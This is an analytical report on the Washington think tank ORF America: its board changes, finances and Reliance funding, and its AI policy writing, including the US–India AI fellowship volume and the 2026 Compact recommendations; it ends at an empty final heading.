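# Observer Research Foundation America: technology policy and US–India AI cooperation

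## What ORF America is, who governs it and who pays for it

Observer Research Foundation America (ORF America) is a small nonprofit policy institute in Washington, DC. It studies problems that face the United States, India and their partners, and brings together officials, business people and researchers from those countries to discuss them. Its four areas of work are international affairs and security, technology policy, energy and climate, and economic development. ORF America is an affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a much larger think tank in New Delhi. The two are separate legal bodies with separate accounts, but they share some leaders.

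ORF America grew out of the job Dhruva Jaishankar took on 15 September 2019, when he joined ORF as director of its US initiative. According to the chronology in its *Annual Report 2021*, ORF America incorporated in Washington on 14 August 2020, obtained tax-exempt status from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on 6 November and held its first board meeting on 22 December. Jaishankar became its executive director. In the same report, he called the institute an "ideas bridge" between India and the United States and acknowledged that Washington already had, by one count, almost 400 think tanks. For 2022, the institute's second full year, its *Annual Report 2022* lists 43 publications and 29 events in nine countries.

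ORF itself was founded in September 1990. Wikipedia's *Observer Research Foundation* lists a staff of 120, a headquarters in Delhi and centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata. ORF first worked on India's domestic reforms and gradually turned to international work. Its best-known events are the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly foreign policy conference, and CyFy, a technology conference. Sunjoy Joshi chairs ORF and Samir Saran is its president. Its funders include Reliance Industries, the Indian conglomerate that owns the telecoms and technology business Jio ("Reliance" below covers its subsidiaries too). Foundations also give ORF grants that are large by ORF America's standards. The Gates Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2024) records one of $2 million over two years for health, climate adaptation, women's leadership and digital public infrastructure. That is nearly as much as ORF America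 received from all sources in 2022.

ORF America works on technology alongside several initiatives between the US and Indian governments, which have confusing names, but it is not a party to them. In 2022 President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), under which the two governments' national security staffs discussed AI, semiconductors, telecoms, space and defence technology. In February 2025 President Donald Trump and Modi announced its successor, TRUST, and launched the COMPACT initiative, a wider framework for defence, trade and technology. In February 2026 ORF America and a US partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, published a set of proposals called the "U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact", which is unconnected to the COMPACT initiative.

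### The board

ORF America started with a board on which outsiders held the majority. The seven directors of 2021 were:

- Sunjoy Joshi of ORF, the chair
- Jane Holl Lute, a former US deputy secretary of homeland security, the co-chair
- Samir Saran of ORF
- Mathew Oommen, president of Reliance Jio
- Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden
- Rachel Pritzker, founder of the Pritzker Innovation Fund
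- David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego

Four of the seven came from neither ORF nor Reliance. Two of those four held roles that matter for oversight, with Bildt chairing the budget and audit committee and Pritzker the nominations committee. Both titles appear in the institute's Form 990 for 2021, the annual return in which US tax-exempt organisations report their income, spending, board and senior pay. In 2022 Marise Payne, a former Australian foreign and defence minister, joined the board, and Pritzker appears to have left it.

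That majority no longer exists. As of late 2025, ORF America's *Board of Directors* page listed Joshi, Saran and Oommen as the three voting directors. Jaishankar sits on the board without a vote, and Bildt, Payne, Lute and Victor now form an advisory council. The change came between the end of 2022 and 31 March 2025. The return for the first three months of 2025, reproduced in the database Siviq, already shows only three voting members.

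On that return ORF America classed all three directors as independent, as it had all seven in 2021. The IRS definition is narrow: roughly, a director counts as independent if the institute does not employ them, pays them no more than $10,000 for other services, and has no reportable business dealings with them or their family. Working for a donor does not disqualify anyone. In the everyday sense the board looks less independent, because ORF's two most senior figures hold two of the three votes and an executive of a major donor holds the third.

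A former director who stays on as an adviser can still complain but cannot block a budget or replace an executive director. Still, there can be innocent reasons to shrink a board, such as the difficulty of convening seven busy people on three continents.

Jaishankar and Sharon Stirling, the chief operating officer, manage the institute. The two people most closely tied to technology policy are Andreas Kuehn, a senior fellow on the staff lists of 2021 and 2022, and Jeffrey Bean, who joined in 2022 as editor. ORF America reported 8 employees on its return for 2021 and 23 on its return for early 2025. The form counts everyone who drew a salary during the year, so the number working at any one time was probably lower.

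### Income and spending

The table's figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the institute's audits. The 2023 figures come from its tax return, as reproduced in InfluenceWatch's profile *Observer Research Foundation America*. The 2024 figures come from the prior-year column of the following year's return.

| Period | Income | Spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from December) | $152,148 | $15 | +$152,133 |
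| 2021 | $2,334,665 | $1,302,498 | +$1,032,167 |
| 2022 | $2,243,134 | $2,253,336 | −$10,202 |
| 2023 | $2,552,866 | $2,986,426 | −$433,560 |
| 2024 | $4,301,537 | $2,830,663 | +$1,470,874 |
| January–March 2025 | $629,266 | $578,295 | +$50,971 |

Contributions to ORF America from its founding to March 2025 total about $12.2 million. They make up almost all of its income. It reports no fees for services and only a few dollars of interest.

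ORF America's annual report puts its 2021 income at $2,481,814, which is $147,149 more than the figure in the table. The table's figure is more reliable because it appears both on the tax return and in ORF America's *Financial Statements, Year Ended December 31, 2021* (2022). The auditors do not discuss the difference, but the annual report probably included most of the institute's first money, $152,148 received in December 2020. The report counts income from 31 December 2020, and the difference is within $5,000 of that sum. The spending figures match to within two dollars.

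The other is an apparent collapse in revenue in 2025, which results from a change in the institute's accounting year. Siviq shows revenue down 85% on 2024 and places ORF America in the bottom percentile of similar nonprofits for revenue growth. But the 2025 return covers only 1 January to 31 March, and the database compares those three months with the twelve before them. Four such quarters would make about $2.5 million, close to the income of 2023. ORF America has presumably moved to a year that ends in March, as India's financial year does. Its first full year would then run from April 2025 to March 2026, with a return due in August 2026, or in February 2027 if the institute takes the six-month extension it took for 2021. ORF America's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* page lists nothing later than 2024.

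The jump in 2024 also needs some discounting, because under US accounting rules a charity books an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years. At the end of 2024 ORF America held about $300,000 in cash and was still waiting for $1.92 million in pledges and grants. Donors had restricted all but $115,727 of its $2.21 million in net assets to particular purposes or periods. So despite a surplus of almost $1.5 million, the institute had very little it could spend freely, and by the end of March 2025 its unrestricted balance had fallen to minus $57,697.

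The databases contain plainer errors too. Siviq shows ORF America owing $413,970 in federal income tax, which would be strange for a tax-exempt body. The sum is almost certainly the remaining rent on its office, which its tax return lists as a lease liability one line below a pre-printed label for income tax. Another database entry, Cause IQ's *Orfamerica*, names Bruce McConnell as chief executive, but the institute's own reports list him as a non-resident fellow.

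### Who the donors are

ORF America relied on a few funders at the start, with four supplying 86% of contributions in 2021 (34%, 21%, 17% and 14%). Its auditors do not name the four, but the annual report for that year lists exactly four donors at $300,000 or more: RIL USA (a Reliance subsidiary), the PepsiCo Foundation, the Dutch foreign ministry and the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank. Part of the EastWest money paid the salaries of employees who had moved from the institute to ORF America, which was building up its early work on cybersecurity. Corporate money made up 47% of funding that year, and Microsoft was among the smaller donors.

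For 2022 the records allow a closer look. ORF America attributed 48% of its funding to companies, 36% to foundations and 16% to governments, and listed its donors in bands:

| Band | Donors in 2022 |
|---|---|
| $500,000 and above | RIL USA |
| $300,000–$499,999 | Dutch foreign ministry; Hewlett Foundation |
| $50,000–$299,999 | Two Gulf-registered Reliance companies (Reliance Industries (Middle East) and Reliance Exploration & Production); Smith Richardson Foundation; Good Ventures; Children's Investment Fund Foundation |
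| $10,000–$50,000 | ClimateWorks |

Nearly half of ORF America's income in 2022 very probably came from a single corporate group, Reliance, which also had an executive on the board. Every company on the donor list belongs to Reliance, and their donation bands add up to at least $600,000. The total was probably much higher, because the corporate share was 48% of $2,243,094, or about $1.08 million. Companies that gave less than $10,000 would not appear on the list, but it would take a great many of them to change this estimate substantially. The other shares also fit the named donors. The government share, for example, is about $359,000, which is within the band for the only government listed.

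Reliance's gifts most likely came without a designated project and made up more than three quarters of the money ORF America could spend at its own discretion. ORF America's *Financial Statements for the Years Ended December 31, 2022 and 2021* lists $1,384,571 in unrestricted gifts for 2022, meaning gifts that donors had not limited to a purpose or a period. These include a Hewlett Foundation grant, recorded in *Observer Research Foundation America* (2022), of $315,000 over 16 months for general operating support. That grant and the 48% corporate share add up to roughly $1.39 million, about $7,000 more than the unrestricted total, a gap that rounding in the 48% could explain. The auditors' list of restricted funds left at the end of the year also includes no Reliance money.

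On this evidence, Reliance was not commissioning particular papers. But unrestricted money pays the salaries and the rent, and personnel alone took half of the institute's spending in 2022. Losing Reliance's funding that year would have meant dismissing people, not just ending a project as losing a project grant would.

Reliance's 48% share may not hold for later years. Total income had nearly doubled by 2024, so the same contribution that year would have made up only about a quarter of it, though Reliance may have given more. Climate foundations seem to account for part of the growth. Impala's *Observer Research Foundation America*, a partly machine-written profile and so a weak source, names the Sequoia Climate Foundation and ClimateWorks among the 2024 donors and puts the largest grant above $500,000.

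### Who paid for the AI work

None of the grants to ORF America that state a purpose were for AI. Hewlett gave general support, and the grant's description mentions cyber dialogues, 5G, semiconductors and clean energy. Cause IQ lists $250,000 from the MacArthur Foundation to draw private capital into India's low-carbon energy transition, and $250,000 from ClimateWorks described only as project support.

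ORF America's audit for 2022 lists $80,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, among its restricted funds. The grant therefore had some condition attached, but the auditors don't state its purpose, so it is not evidence of AI funding. Good Ventures has financed a large share of the world's AI safety research, but it also pays for work on air pollution in South Asia, and air quality was on ORF America's agenda at the time.

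One grant for AI went to ORF in New Delhi rather than ORF America. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page lists it as $50,000, awarded in 2026 for a policy brief on AI and inclusion. ORF in New Delhi also received $150,000 from the Hewlett Foundation towards cyber policy in 2020. The Hewlett Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* (2020) dates that grant three days before ORF America came into existence.

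ORF America's tax returns reveal little about who paid for its AI work. For early 2025 it described its technology programme in the same words as in 2021, listing cyber norms, 5G and semiconductors but not AI. Unrestricted money may well have paid for some of the AI work, which would make Reliance one of its backers, but this is an inference from how core funding works and no document confirms it.

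### Independence and the safeguards

The worry about independence is that ORF America argues for closer US–India cooperation in telecoms, semiconductors and AI, from which a company like Reliance stands to gain. Reliance sells telecoms services and is building a technology business. Oommen sits on the board and co-chairs the institute's AI dialogue.

There are three safeguards against this, and disclosure is probably the best. ORF America's donor policy bars anonymous gifts and money from social welfare groups engaged mainly in politics. It also requires a written agreement setting out the conditions of each gift and commits the institute to naming all its donors. US law lets a public charity keep contributors' names out of the public copy of its tax return, but the 2021 return on ORF America's website includes them, with amounts. The calculation about Reliance above is possible only because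 the institute publishes so much. Its disclosure has limits, since donation bands hide exact sums and the 2022 list stops at $10,000, but many think tanks disclose less.

Two different firms carried out ORF America's yearly audits for 2021 and 2022, and both gave a clean opinion, which means they found the figures fairly stated. Auditors do not check whether a donor influenced a paper. On its return for January to March 2025, ORF America answered "no" when asked if it had audited accounts. This is weak evidence that the period went unaudited, because a longer audit may cover those three months.

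The rules on conflicts of interest come closest to addressing the concern, but they were more workable when the board had seven directors. According to the return on Siviq, every director, officer and employee signs a declaration each year, and the directors' version comes with a list of major donors, vendors and business relationships. A director with a conflict takes no part in the discussion and cannot vote. On the larger board, Oommen's withdrawal from a decision about Reliance would have left six directors, four of them with no tie to ORF. Today it would leave Joshi and Saran, who run an organisation that Reliance also funds. In a dispute with ORF itself, for instance over the intellectual property licence that the two bodies signed in 2021, Joshi and Saran would have to withdraw, and Oommen would decide alone.

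None of this shows that a donor has ever changed a conclusion, and financial records could not show it, because they don't record dropped topics, softened drafts or telephone calls. Donors can also have influence without applying any pressure, through the institute's choices of whom to hire and what to study. An ORF America author who argues for easier chip exports to India may sincerely hold that view, and one would expect it from an institute whose purpose is to bring the two countries closer, whoever funded it. The donor list is still a reason to read papers on telecoms, chips and data centres, where Reliance has money at stake, more carefully than those on Afghanistan or Indian democracy.

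## Research papers and the US–India AI fellowship

In its technology writing, ORF America first covered computer security, then semiconductors, and AI became a main subject only from about 2024. The early work centred on the Global Cyber Policy Dialogues, a series of regional meetings on cybercrime and on how states should behave online. The Dutch foreign ministry, one of the institute's largest early donors, appears to have paid for them. Jeffrey D. Bean still carries out the dialogues' activities, according to ORF America's page about him. The institute's publications on these subjects include a report on cybercrime in the Western Balkans and a contribution to United Nations talks on cyber security in March 2024.

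In *Rethinking the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2021), an essay for ORF America that ORF republished, Michael Depp argued that commentators were wrong to judge national progress in AI by who deployed AI systems or spent the most on them. Depp wrote that these systems were fragile and hard to understand, and that errors in as little as 3% of the training data could badly damage them. Trusting one with something important therefore showed a government's appetite for risk rather than its technical skill. Depp preferred to count scientists, cited papers, universities, science students and general research spending, and to use several measures at once because any single one is easy to game.

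The essay is now mainly of historical interest. Depp assumed every problem needs its own AI system, so software for directing traffic is useless for driving a car. He expected general AI to remain "elusive if not impossible". General-purpose language models have since overturned the assumption and made the forecast look poor. Depp mentioned computing hardware only in passing, although access to it soon became a central concern of US export policy and of ORF America's technology writing.

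### Semiconductors and export controls

Bean opposes cutting China off completely from American chip technology. He told Medill News Service that total decoupling would be "highly damaging" to both countries, in remarks reproduced in ORF America's *Bean on Semiconductor Export Controls and Problems with U.S.-China Decoupling*. US chip firms earn a significant part of their revenue in China, which helps fund the research that keeps them ahead, so a complete ban would weaken the lead it is meant to protect.

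Bean gave no figures, and his argument works only against a complete ban. Choosing the limits of a partial ban would also require weighing the lost research money against the computing power China gains from the advanced chips sold to it. The US has kept a partial ban. Zeena Nisar, one of the AI fellows, lists tighter controls on advanced chips in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Her chapter appears in *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (2025), which Kuehn and Anulekha Nandi edited from the fellows' work.

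The United States has its own chip supply problem, which Bean and Kuehn discussed in "The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge". According to the summary on ORF America's *Jeffrey Bean* page, they argued that as the Pentagon adopts more AI, it needs access to the most advanced factories for "edge" chips, which run AI inside a device such as a drone, and secure cloud computing for heavier work. The concentration of chipmaking in East Asia supports their argument. Divyansh Kaushik, another fellow, notes that Taiwan and South Korea hold nearly all the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres. Subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 are easing the problem only slowly. Kaushik cites an industry projection that the US share of world capacity for chips of every kind will rise from 10% to 14% by 2032.

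Bean's most detailed piece on AI policy concerns the AI diffusion rule, with which the Biden administration tried to manage chip sales to the whole world. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, to take effect on 15 May. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1**, most close US allies: companies based there could buy advanced AI chips without limit.
- **Tier 2**, a broad middle group that included India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE): buyers faced limits on chips for data centres.
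- **Tier 3**, adversaries such as China, Russia and North Korea: existing bans stayed in place.

Nisar explains that under the rule, even a cloud company with trusted status could have placed no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule would also have introduced the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), a note from the law firm Steptoe.

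The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Bean, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* (2025), agreed with critics that it was too broad, too rigid and hard to enforce, and that it might push partners towards Chinese suppliers. The rule also clashed with a promise that Trump and Modi had made in February to speed up building AI infrastructure in India. But Bean did not think repeal solved the underlying problem. Separate deals with each country would stretch the Commerce Department, which has to negotiate and enforce them. Chinese companies could also still rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips.

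Bean's main evidence was a set of new deals in the Gulf, including the UAE's preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia GPUs a year through 2027. He did not know what the Gulf states had promised about Chinese access, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that some limits existed. That is a large assumption, since the security of the deals depends on those limits.

Like Bean, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted that repeal would settle the matter. It noted in May 2025 that chip smuggling had spread to Southeast Asia and might move to India if controls tightened there. Officials tired of chasing smugglers from country to country, it suggested, could return to something like the three tiers. Bean complained in 2025 of Washington's "oscillating policy", and US policy has kept shifting since. In 2026 the White House used export controls to block all foreign access to Mythos and Fable, new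 AI models from the US company Anthropic. Earlier that month India had been among the first countries to receive wider access to Mythos. The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips India could buy, whereas this decision shut it out of particular models.

### The AI papers of 2026

Kuehn argued in 2026 that leadership in AI now depends on being able to fund, power and expand the infrastructure behind the models, and no longer on having the best ones. Applying this idea to India in *Why Technology Alliances Matter* (2026), he wrote that AI will spread through the partnership only if the two countries have working applications, enough compute, skilled workers and compatible rules, which are the four headings of the Compact report. This nearly reverses the position of Depp, who thought that deployment revealed little about who was ahead. Kuehn treats the worldwide spread of a country's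 technology as what countries are competing to achieve.

Large investments support Kuehn's view. Jaishankar and Bean report in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* (2026) that Google has begun building a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and that Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion in India over four years. The same commentary also contains the best evidence against him. Jaishankar and Bean saw the block on Mythos and Fable as a reason to worry about American reliability, which it would hardly be if the best models no longer mattered. A data centre in India is worth less to its users if Washington can withdraw the models they want to run on it.

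Other 2026 papers cover rules and supply chains. ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure* (2026) argues for combining open technical standards with India's practice of building rules into national digital platforms, which serve more than a billion people. Bean has written twice about Pax Silica, a US-led grouping meant to secure supplies of chips, AI hardware and critical minerals. He first warned that it would under-deliver without further steps. He later acknowledged criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused, but called it the best-placed initiative of its kind.

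### The fellowship

ORF and ORF America launched the US–India AI Fellowship Program in September 2024 for people early or midway through their careers. It ran from October 2024 to September 2025 and had 20 fellows, ten from each country. They met in Abu Dhabi in January 2025, in New Delhi in March and in Washington in September, with online lectures and workshops in between. Some also attended ORF conferences in Armenia and France, or ORF America's AI dialogue in Washington in June.

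According to the list on ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program* page, six of the 20 fellows held public posts, three Indian and three American. The Indians worked for the meteorological department, the government's Space Control Centre and MeitY, where Anish Somani was a programme director for the IndiaAI Mission. The Americans were a State Department officer, an instructor at the West Point military academy and Nisar, who advised a national commission on biotechnology. The other fellows came from universities, research institutes, consultancies and companies such as Comcast and Salesforce, and none of the 20 worked for Reliance.

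The officials gave the programme direct contact with both governments, but this is hard to see in its published work. Sixteen fellows wrote chapters for the volume. Somani and Alexa Wehsener, the State Department officer, did not, although their jobs were among the closest to the subject. This may be because officials often need permission to publish.

There is no sign yet of a second cohort, although the organisers called the 2024–25 group "inaugural", which suggests that they planned one. In February 2026, five months after the programme ended, the fellowship page still listed only the original 20 fellows. It is also unclear who paid, because the acknowledgements in the volume's introduction name no funder.

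### The fellows' proposals

The volume came out in September 2025 and has 16 chapters in four parts:

| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and strategic context | 4 | Official US–India initiatives; shared AI priorities; infrastructure along a trade corridor; the AI "race" |
| Economic, industrial and technological conditions | 4 | Compute; semiconductors; the future of work; sustainability |
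| Partnerships and sectors | 5 | Health; weather forecasting; defence; space; open networks for digital trade |
| Forms of AI governance | 3 | Vulnerability databases; fairness; a taxonomy of harms |

Megha Shrivastava's chapter is about India's shortage of compute. According to figures she cites, India produces 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data-centre capacity. She wants to close the gap mainly through partnerships between Indian and American companies, along with shared clusters for training AI models and looser US export caps. American firms would gain cheap engineers, plentiful data and a large market. She especially emphasises India's 1,700 "global capability centres", offices where multinationals run technology work for their parent companies. Microsoft's centre, for example, helps design the AI infrastructure of its Azure cloud service.

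The weakest step in Shrivastava's argument is the one from these offices to compute that Indians can use. Microsoft's engineers in India work on systems that Microsoft owns, and their skill does not give Indian start-ups more GPUs. Shrivastava wants a "sovereign" base for AI, but her plan could put more machines on Indian soil and leave American companies and export officials in control of them. She also overstates what India has to offer. She describes its data as high-quality, but Raj Shekhar writes in the same volume that much of India's public data is not digitised or machine-readable. She writes that India has over 34% of the world's science and technology graduates, but she probably misread the share of India's own graduates who studied those subjects, since the article she cites compares how commonly students in different countries choose them.

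Reliance would gain from a policy like Shrivastava's. Shekhar notes that the company has bought Nvidia GPUs and plans a three-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar. But Shrivastava does not mention Reliance, and many people with no tie to the company want India to build data centres.

Kaushik would spread such facilities much further. He proposes adding a "Secure and Aligned AI Initiative" to the India–Middle East–Europe Economic Corridor, a plan for railways, ports, cables and pipelines that India, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and European partners announced in 2023. The initiative would be a jointly financed network of secure data centres along the route and in poorer countries beyond it. The United States would supply the chips, India would supply the engineers, and Gulf funds and development banks would provide much of the money. "Aligned" here refers to the political interests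 of states, not to whether an AI system does what people intend, as it does in AI safety research.

His reason is that many countries now depend on Chinese digital infrastructure, but his evidence is weak on the most important points. He says that over 70% of countries with Chinese AI surveillance systems have seen privacy protections decline since 2020, and that nearly 83% of technology agreements under China's Belt and Road Initiative require data-sharing. For both figures he cites only an earlier article of his own. Even if the 70% figure is right, it would mean little without the rate for countries that bought no Chinese systems. A table in the chapter also compares the aims of his proposed network with the alleged record of China's existing one, which favors his proposal because it has no record to criticize.

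The choice of partners is a more basic difficulty. Kaushik reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have Huawei 5G networks, that both conduct extensive surveillance, and that sensitive technology might leak through them to restricted buyers. Yet his scheme relies on their money and would put advanced chips on their territory. He calls for export controls and monitoring of how buyers use the chips, but does not say who would inspect a data centre or what would happen after a violation. Bean's worry about the Commerce Department's capacity applies even more strongly here.

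Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at Comcast, writes about flaws in AI models and the software around them. Security teams now rely on a common system that gives each known flaw an identifier and a severity score, and on a US government database that publishes them. Garg finds this arrangement slow, short of context and vulnerable to funding problems at a single agency. He proposes that groups of developers who use the same AI models keep their own databases, with their own rules for accepting reports and scoring severity. The idea draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing how communities can manage shared forests and fisheries without relying wholly on the state or the market.

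Garg's best example is "slopsquatting". AI models that write code sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist, and attackers publish malicious packages under those names. Because models tend to repeat the same made-up names, a community could find those names and register harmless placeholders under them first. Garg suggests that India and the United States might begin with a shared collection of models for email security.

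The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Garg says that a developer who finds a community's rules too strict can leave, and treats this as a healthy check on the rules. But the developers with the most flaws to hide have the most reason to leave, and the community can't easily do without a popular model. Garg criticises the existing system because listing a flaw can depend on the vendor's consent, but a threat to leave would give vendors much the same power. Separate databases could also give one flaw several different scores, which would make work harder for small security teams that use models from more than one community.

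Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute asks who should decide what counts as a harm. He argues that general lists of AI risks miss much of what happens in a particular society, and that people in former colonies may distrust standards written abroad. He borrows from research on human rights law the method of "vernacularisation", in which communities adapt global principles to their own values. He then outlines three main groups of harm that AI could do to democracy in India and the United States: damage to public information, government by unaccountable technical systems, and misuse of resources such as water and skilled labour.

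Indians often share news through direct messaging services such as WhatsApp, while Americans prefer more public platforms. Some common ways of stopping harmful content work less well on direct messaging services. The surveillance concerns in Indian sources are about the Aadhaar biometric identity system, while those in American sources are about facial recognition at airports.

Kennedy did not use the method he recommends. Vernacularisation is supposed to start from communities, but he worked from official papers, journalism and academic research, in English or in digital translation, so his taxonomy mostly reflects what specialists and reporters think. He acknowledges this, calls the taxonomy a "toy" and presents it as a plan for joint research.

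### Growth, strategy and AI risk

Only the three governance chapters are mainly about the risks of AI, and they fill about a fifth of the pages. They cover security flaws, unfair decisions and damage to democracy. No chapter is mainly about AI systems that escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, though Shekhar mentions the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons. Shekhar also proposes that the two countries' AI safety institutes run joint tests, but safety is one of five priorities in that chapter, and Shekhar argues for common standards partly because they would help trade. Most of the volume is about economic growth, useful applications and competition with China.

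Nearly all this writing, by staff and fellows, relies on official documents, industry figures and other people's research. An exception on ORF America's list of technology papers is a chapter by Kuehn and Trisha Ray, who interviewed officials, trade associations and company decision-makers. Readers can judge from the other essays what the writers want and whether their reasoning is coherent, but not whether the policies would work. None of the four fellows reports a trial of their proposal. The chapters don't commit ORF America to any position, since the volume carries a disclaimer that all views are the authors' own. But the two institutes chose the fellows and edited the book, so its emphasis on growth and strategy is a fair guide to the institutes' interests.

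## The US–India AI dialogue and its 2026 recommendations

ORF America issued the 18 recommendations in the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* ("the Compact report" below) in its own name, whereas the fellows wrote only for themselves. It developed the recommendations with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US institute that works on technology and national security, based on two meetings.

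### How the Compact report came about

The meetings formed a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials, business people and experts meet outside formal negotiation. The organisers initially planned for 20 to 30 participants, according to ORF America's *U.S.-India Technology Cooperation Track 1.5 Dialogue*. More than 60 came to the first meeting, in Washington on 3 June 2025. ORF America reports that Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's president, and Mathew Oommen, chief executive of Jio Platforms, argued there for the official TRUST initiative.

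Expert groups then worked on applications, infrastructure, talent and policy. From 11 to 13 November, over 60 people met in New Delhi to discuss draft recommendations, according to ORF America's *Second U.S.-India AI and Technology Dialogue meets in Delhi*. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry (MeitY), urged cooperation with American companies on data centres. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme, recognised the meeting as an official forerunner of India's AI Impact Summit. The Compact report appeared on 10 February 2026, the week before the summit and four days after Washington and New Delhi announced an interim trade framework to ease their tariff dispute.

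Oommen co-chaired the dialogue with Kenneth Juster, a former US ambassador to India. In the report, the two institutes count over 120 experts, while SCSP says more than 150 on its web page. The lower figure seems to be the combined attendance at both meetings, so anyone who attended both would be counted twice. The higher figure may include the expert groups, but SCSP does not explain it.

The acknowledgements name 13 outside contributors. Two are officials: David Jea of the US embassy in Delhi and Anish Somani, one of the AI fellows, who was by then working for the summit's secretariat. The other 11 work for companies, investors, law firms or a software trade association, including AMD, Microsoft Research India and Tata Consultancy Services. None is from a university or civil society group, although the institutes say such people took part.

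The report is therefore evidence of what an invited group with a strong business presence would support, but it cannot show whether the proposals would work. The extent of that support is also hard to measure, because the institutes drew on "many, though not all" of the contributions and do not record who objected to what. Officials were also hearing from other groups, for example at a Track 1.5 meeting that Carnegie India held in April 2025 on the planned US–India roadmap for AI infrastructure (Chaudhuri and Mohanty 2025).

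### The 18 recommendations

| | Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | | |
| A1 | AI Coalition to choose and spread applications | US commerce secretary, Indian IT minister, companies, national laboratories |
| A2 | Joint protocols for sharing AI-related cyber threats | Cybersecurity agencies and military cyber commands |
| A3 | Portal for US firms to add security services to India's digital identity and payment systems | Digital India Corporation and the bodies that run those systems |
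| A4 | AI in defence talks, research and military exercises | Defence and foreign ministries |
| **Infrastructure** | | |
| B1 | "Full-stack" AI infrastructure programme | US Commerce Department, MeitY |
| B2 | Coordinated semiconductor policies | US Commerce Department, MeitY, India Semiconductor Mission |
| B3 | Joint financing programme | Both countries' export–import banks, a US development bank, an Indian infrastructure fund |
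| B4 | Single window for Indian permits | Invest India, India's industry department |
| B5 | Supply of used US GPUs to India | US firms; a working group under the Indian prime minister's office |
| **Talent** | | |
| C1 | Yearly forecast of AI labour needs | US Labor Department, Indian education ministry |
| C2 | Shared certificates for AI skills | US Labor Department, National Science Foundation, MeitY |
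| C3 | Training and apprenticeship network | Companies and universities |
| C4 | Research and innovation accelerator | White House science office, India's chief scientific adviser and research foundation |
| **Policy** | | |
| D1 | AI Standards Council | US and Indian standards bodies |
| D2 | Data-sharing framework | US Commerce Department, MeitY |
| D3 | Ownership rules for jointly developed AI | US commerce secretary, Indian IT minister, trade representatives |
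| D4 | Public trust campaign | Both labour ministries |
| D5 | Online guide to export controls and other rules | Invest India, finance and trade departments |

SCSP and ORF America name a responsible agency for almost every proposal. None of the 18 has a budget, and even B3, which is about money, gives no sum. Few specify timing. The labour forecast and the Standards Council's review of its priorities would both be annual, but B5 asks for a "time-bound" policy without saying how long it should take. The institutes do not rank the proposals.

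The AI Coalition (A1) comes closest to a steering body for the partnership. Its members would pick applications such as weather forecasting, diagnostics for rural clinics and ship monitoring. They would test these in joint pilots and promote the successful ones in both countries and in other developing countries, as an alternative to Chinese products. American companies would gain a very large market for testing their products, while India would get useful applications and a role in exporting them. However, companies on the Coalition would help set priorities for products they hope to sell, and the institutes suggest no rule for handling that conflict of interest.

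Under B1, the Commerce Department and MeitY would identify what American and Indian firms can jointly supply at every level of AI infrastructure, from data centres and cloud services to models and network connections. The programme would include vetted suppliers, faster procurement and a mix of public and private finance, so that companies could sell the whole package in India and in third countries. India would gain affordable access to advanced compute, and US firms would gain one of the fastest-growing AI markets. It is much less clear which parts of the package Indian companies would make. B1, B3 and B4 would all help firms that build data centres in India, including Reliance, a major donor to ORF America.

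The Standards Council (D1) would bring together the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Indian Standards to identify and align the most important AI standards. If each country also accepted the other's tests, a company could sell in both markets without paying for two sets. This would require each government to trust the other's testers, and the institutes ask the council only to "explore pathways" towards mutual acceptance.

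The data-sharing framework (D2) would cover exchanges between governments, between companies, and between governments and companies. It has to remove legal barriers to sharing while respecting Indian rules about where data may be kept. The institutes' best proposal for doing both is a "federated" system, in which each side usually trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the data never leaves the country. They also propose a pilot that would combine American and Indian weather records to improve food security. This is a sensible start, but weather records contain little personal information, so a successful pilot would reveal little about the hardest legal questions.

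### From working group to Coalition

ORF America's list of conclusions from the Delhi meeting had included a different idea for a joint body, a working group of Indian and American officials who would deal with investment, infrastructure, data, permits and export controls. The group would loosely coordinate the existing forums and bring in business when needed.

In the final text, cabinet members chair the body and companies belong to it from the start. Its main job is to choose and promote applications, whereas the working group would mostly have cleared obstacles between the two governments. Proposal B4 now covers permits and D2 covers data, both of which had been among the working group's tasks.

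SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment* reports that participants in Delhi had pushed to loosen export controls, but the 18 recommendations include no explicit request that Washington do so. Recommendation D5 would only collect the existing rules in one place. The institutes do not explain the omission, but they may have judged that the Trump administration would not welcome such a request. In June 2026 Jaishankar and Bean called for the two governments to revive a high-technology dialogue covering export controls, digital trade and cybersecurity. Such a dialogue would be closer to the working group than to the Coalition.

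### Used GPUs for India

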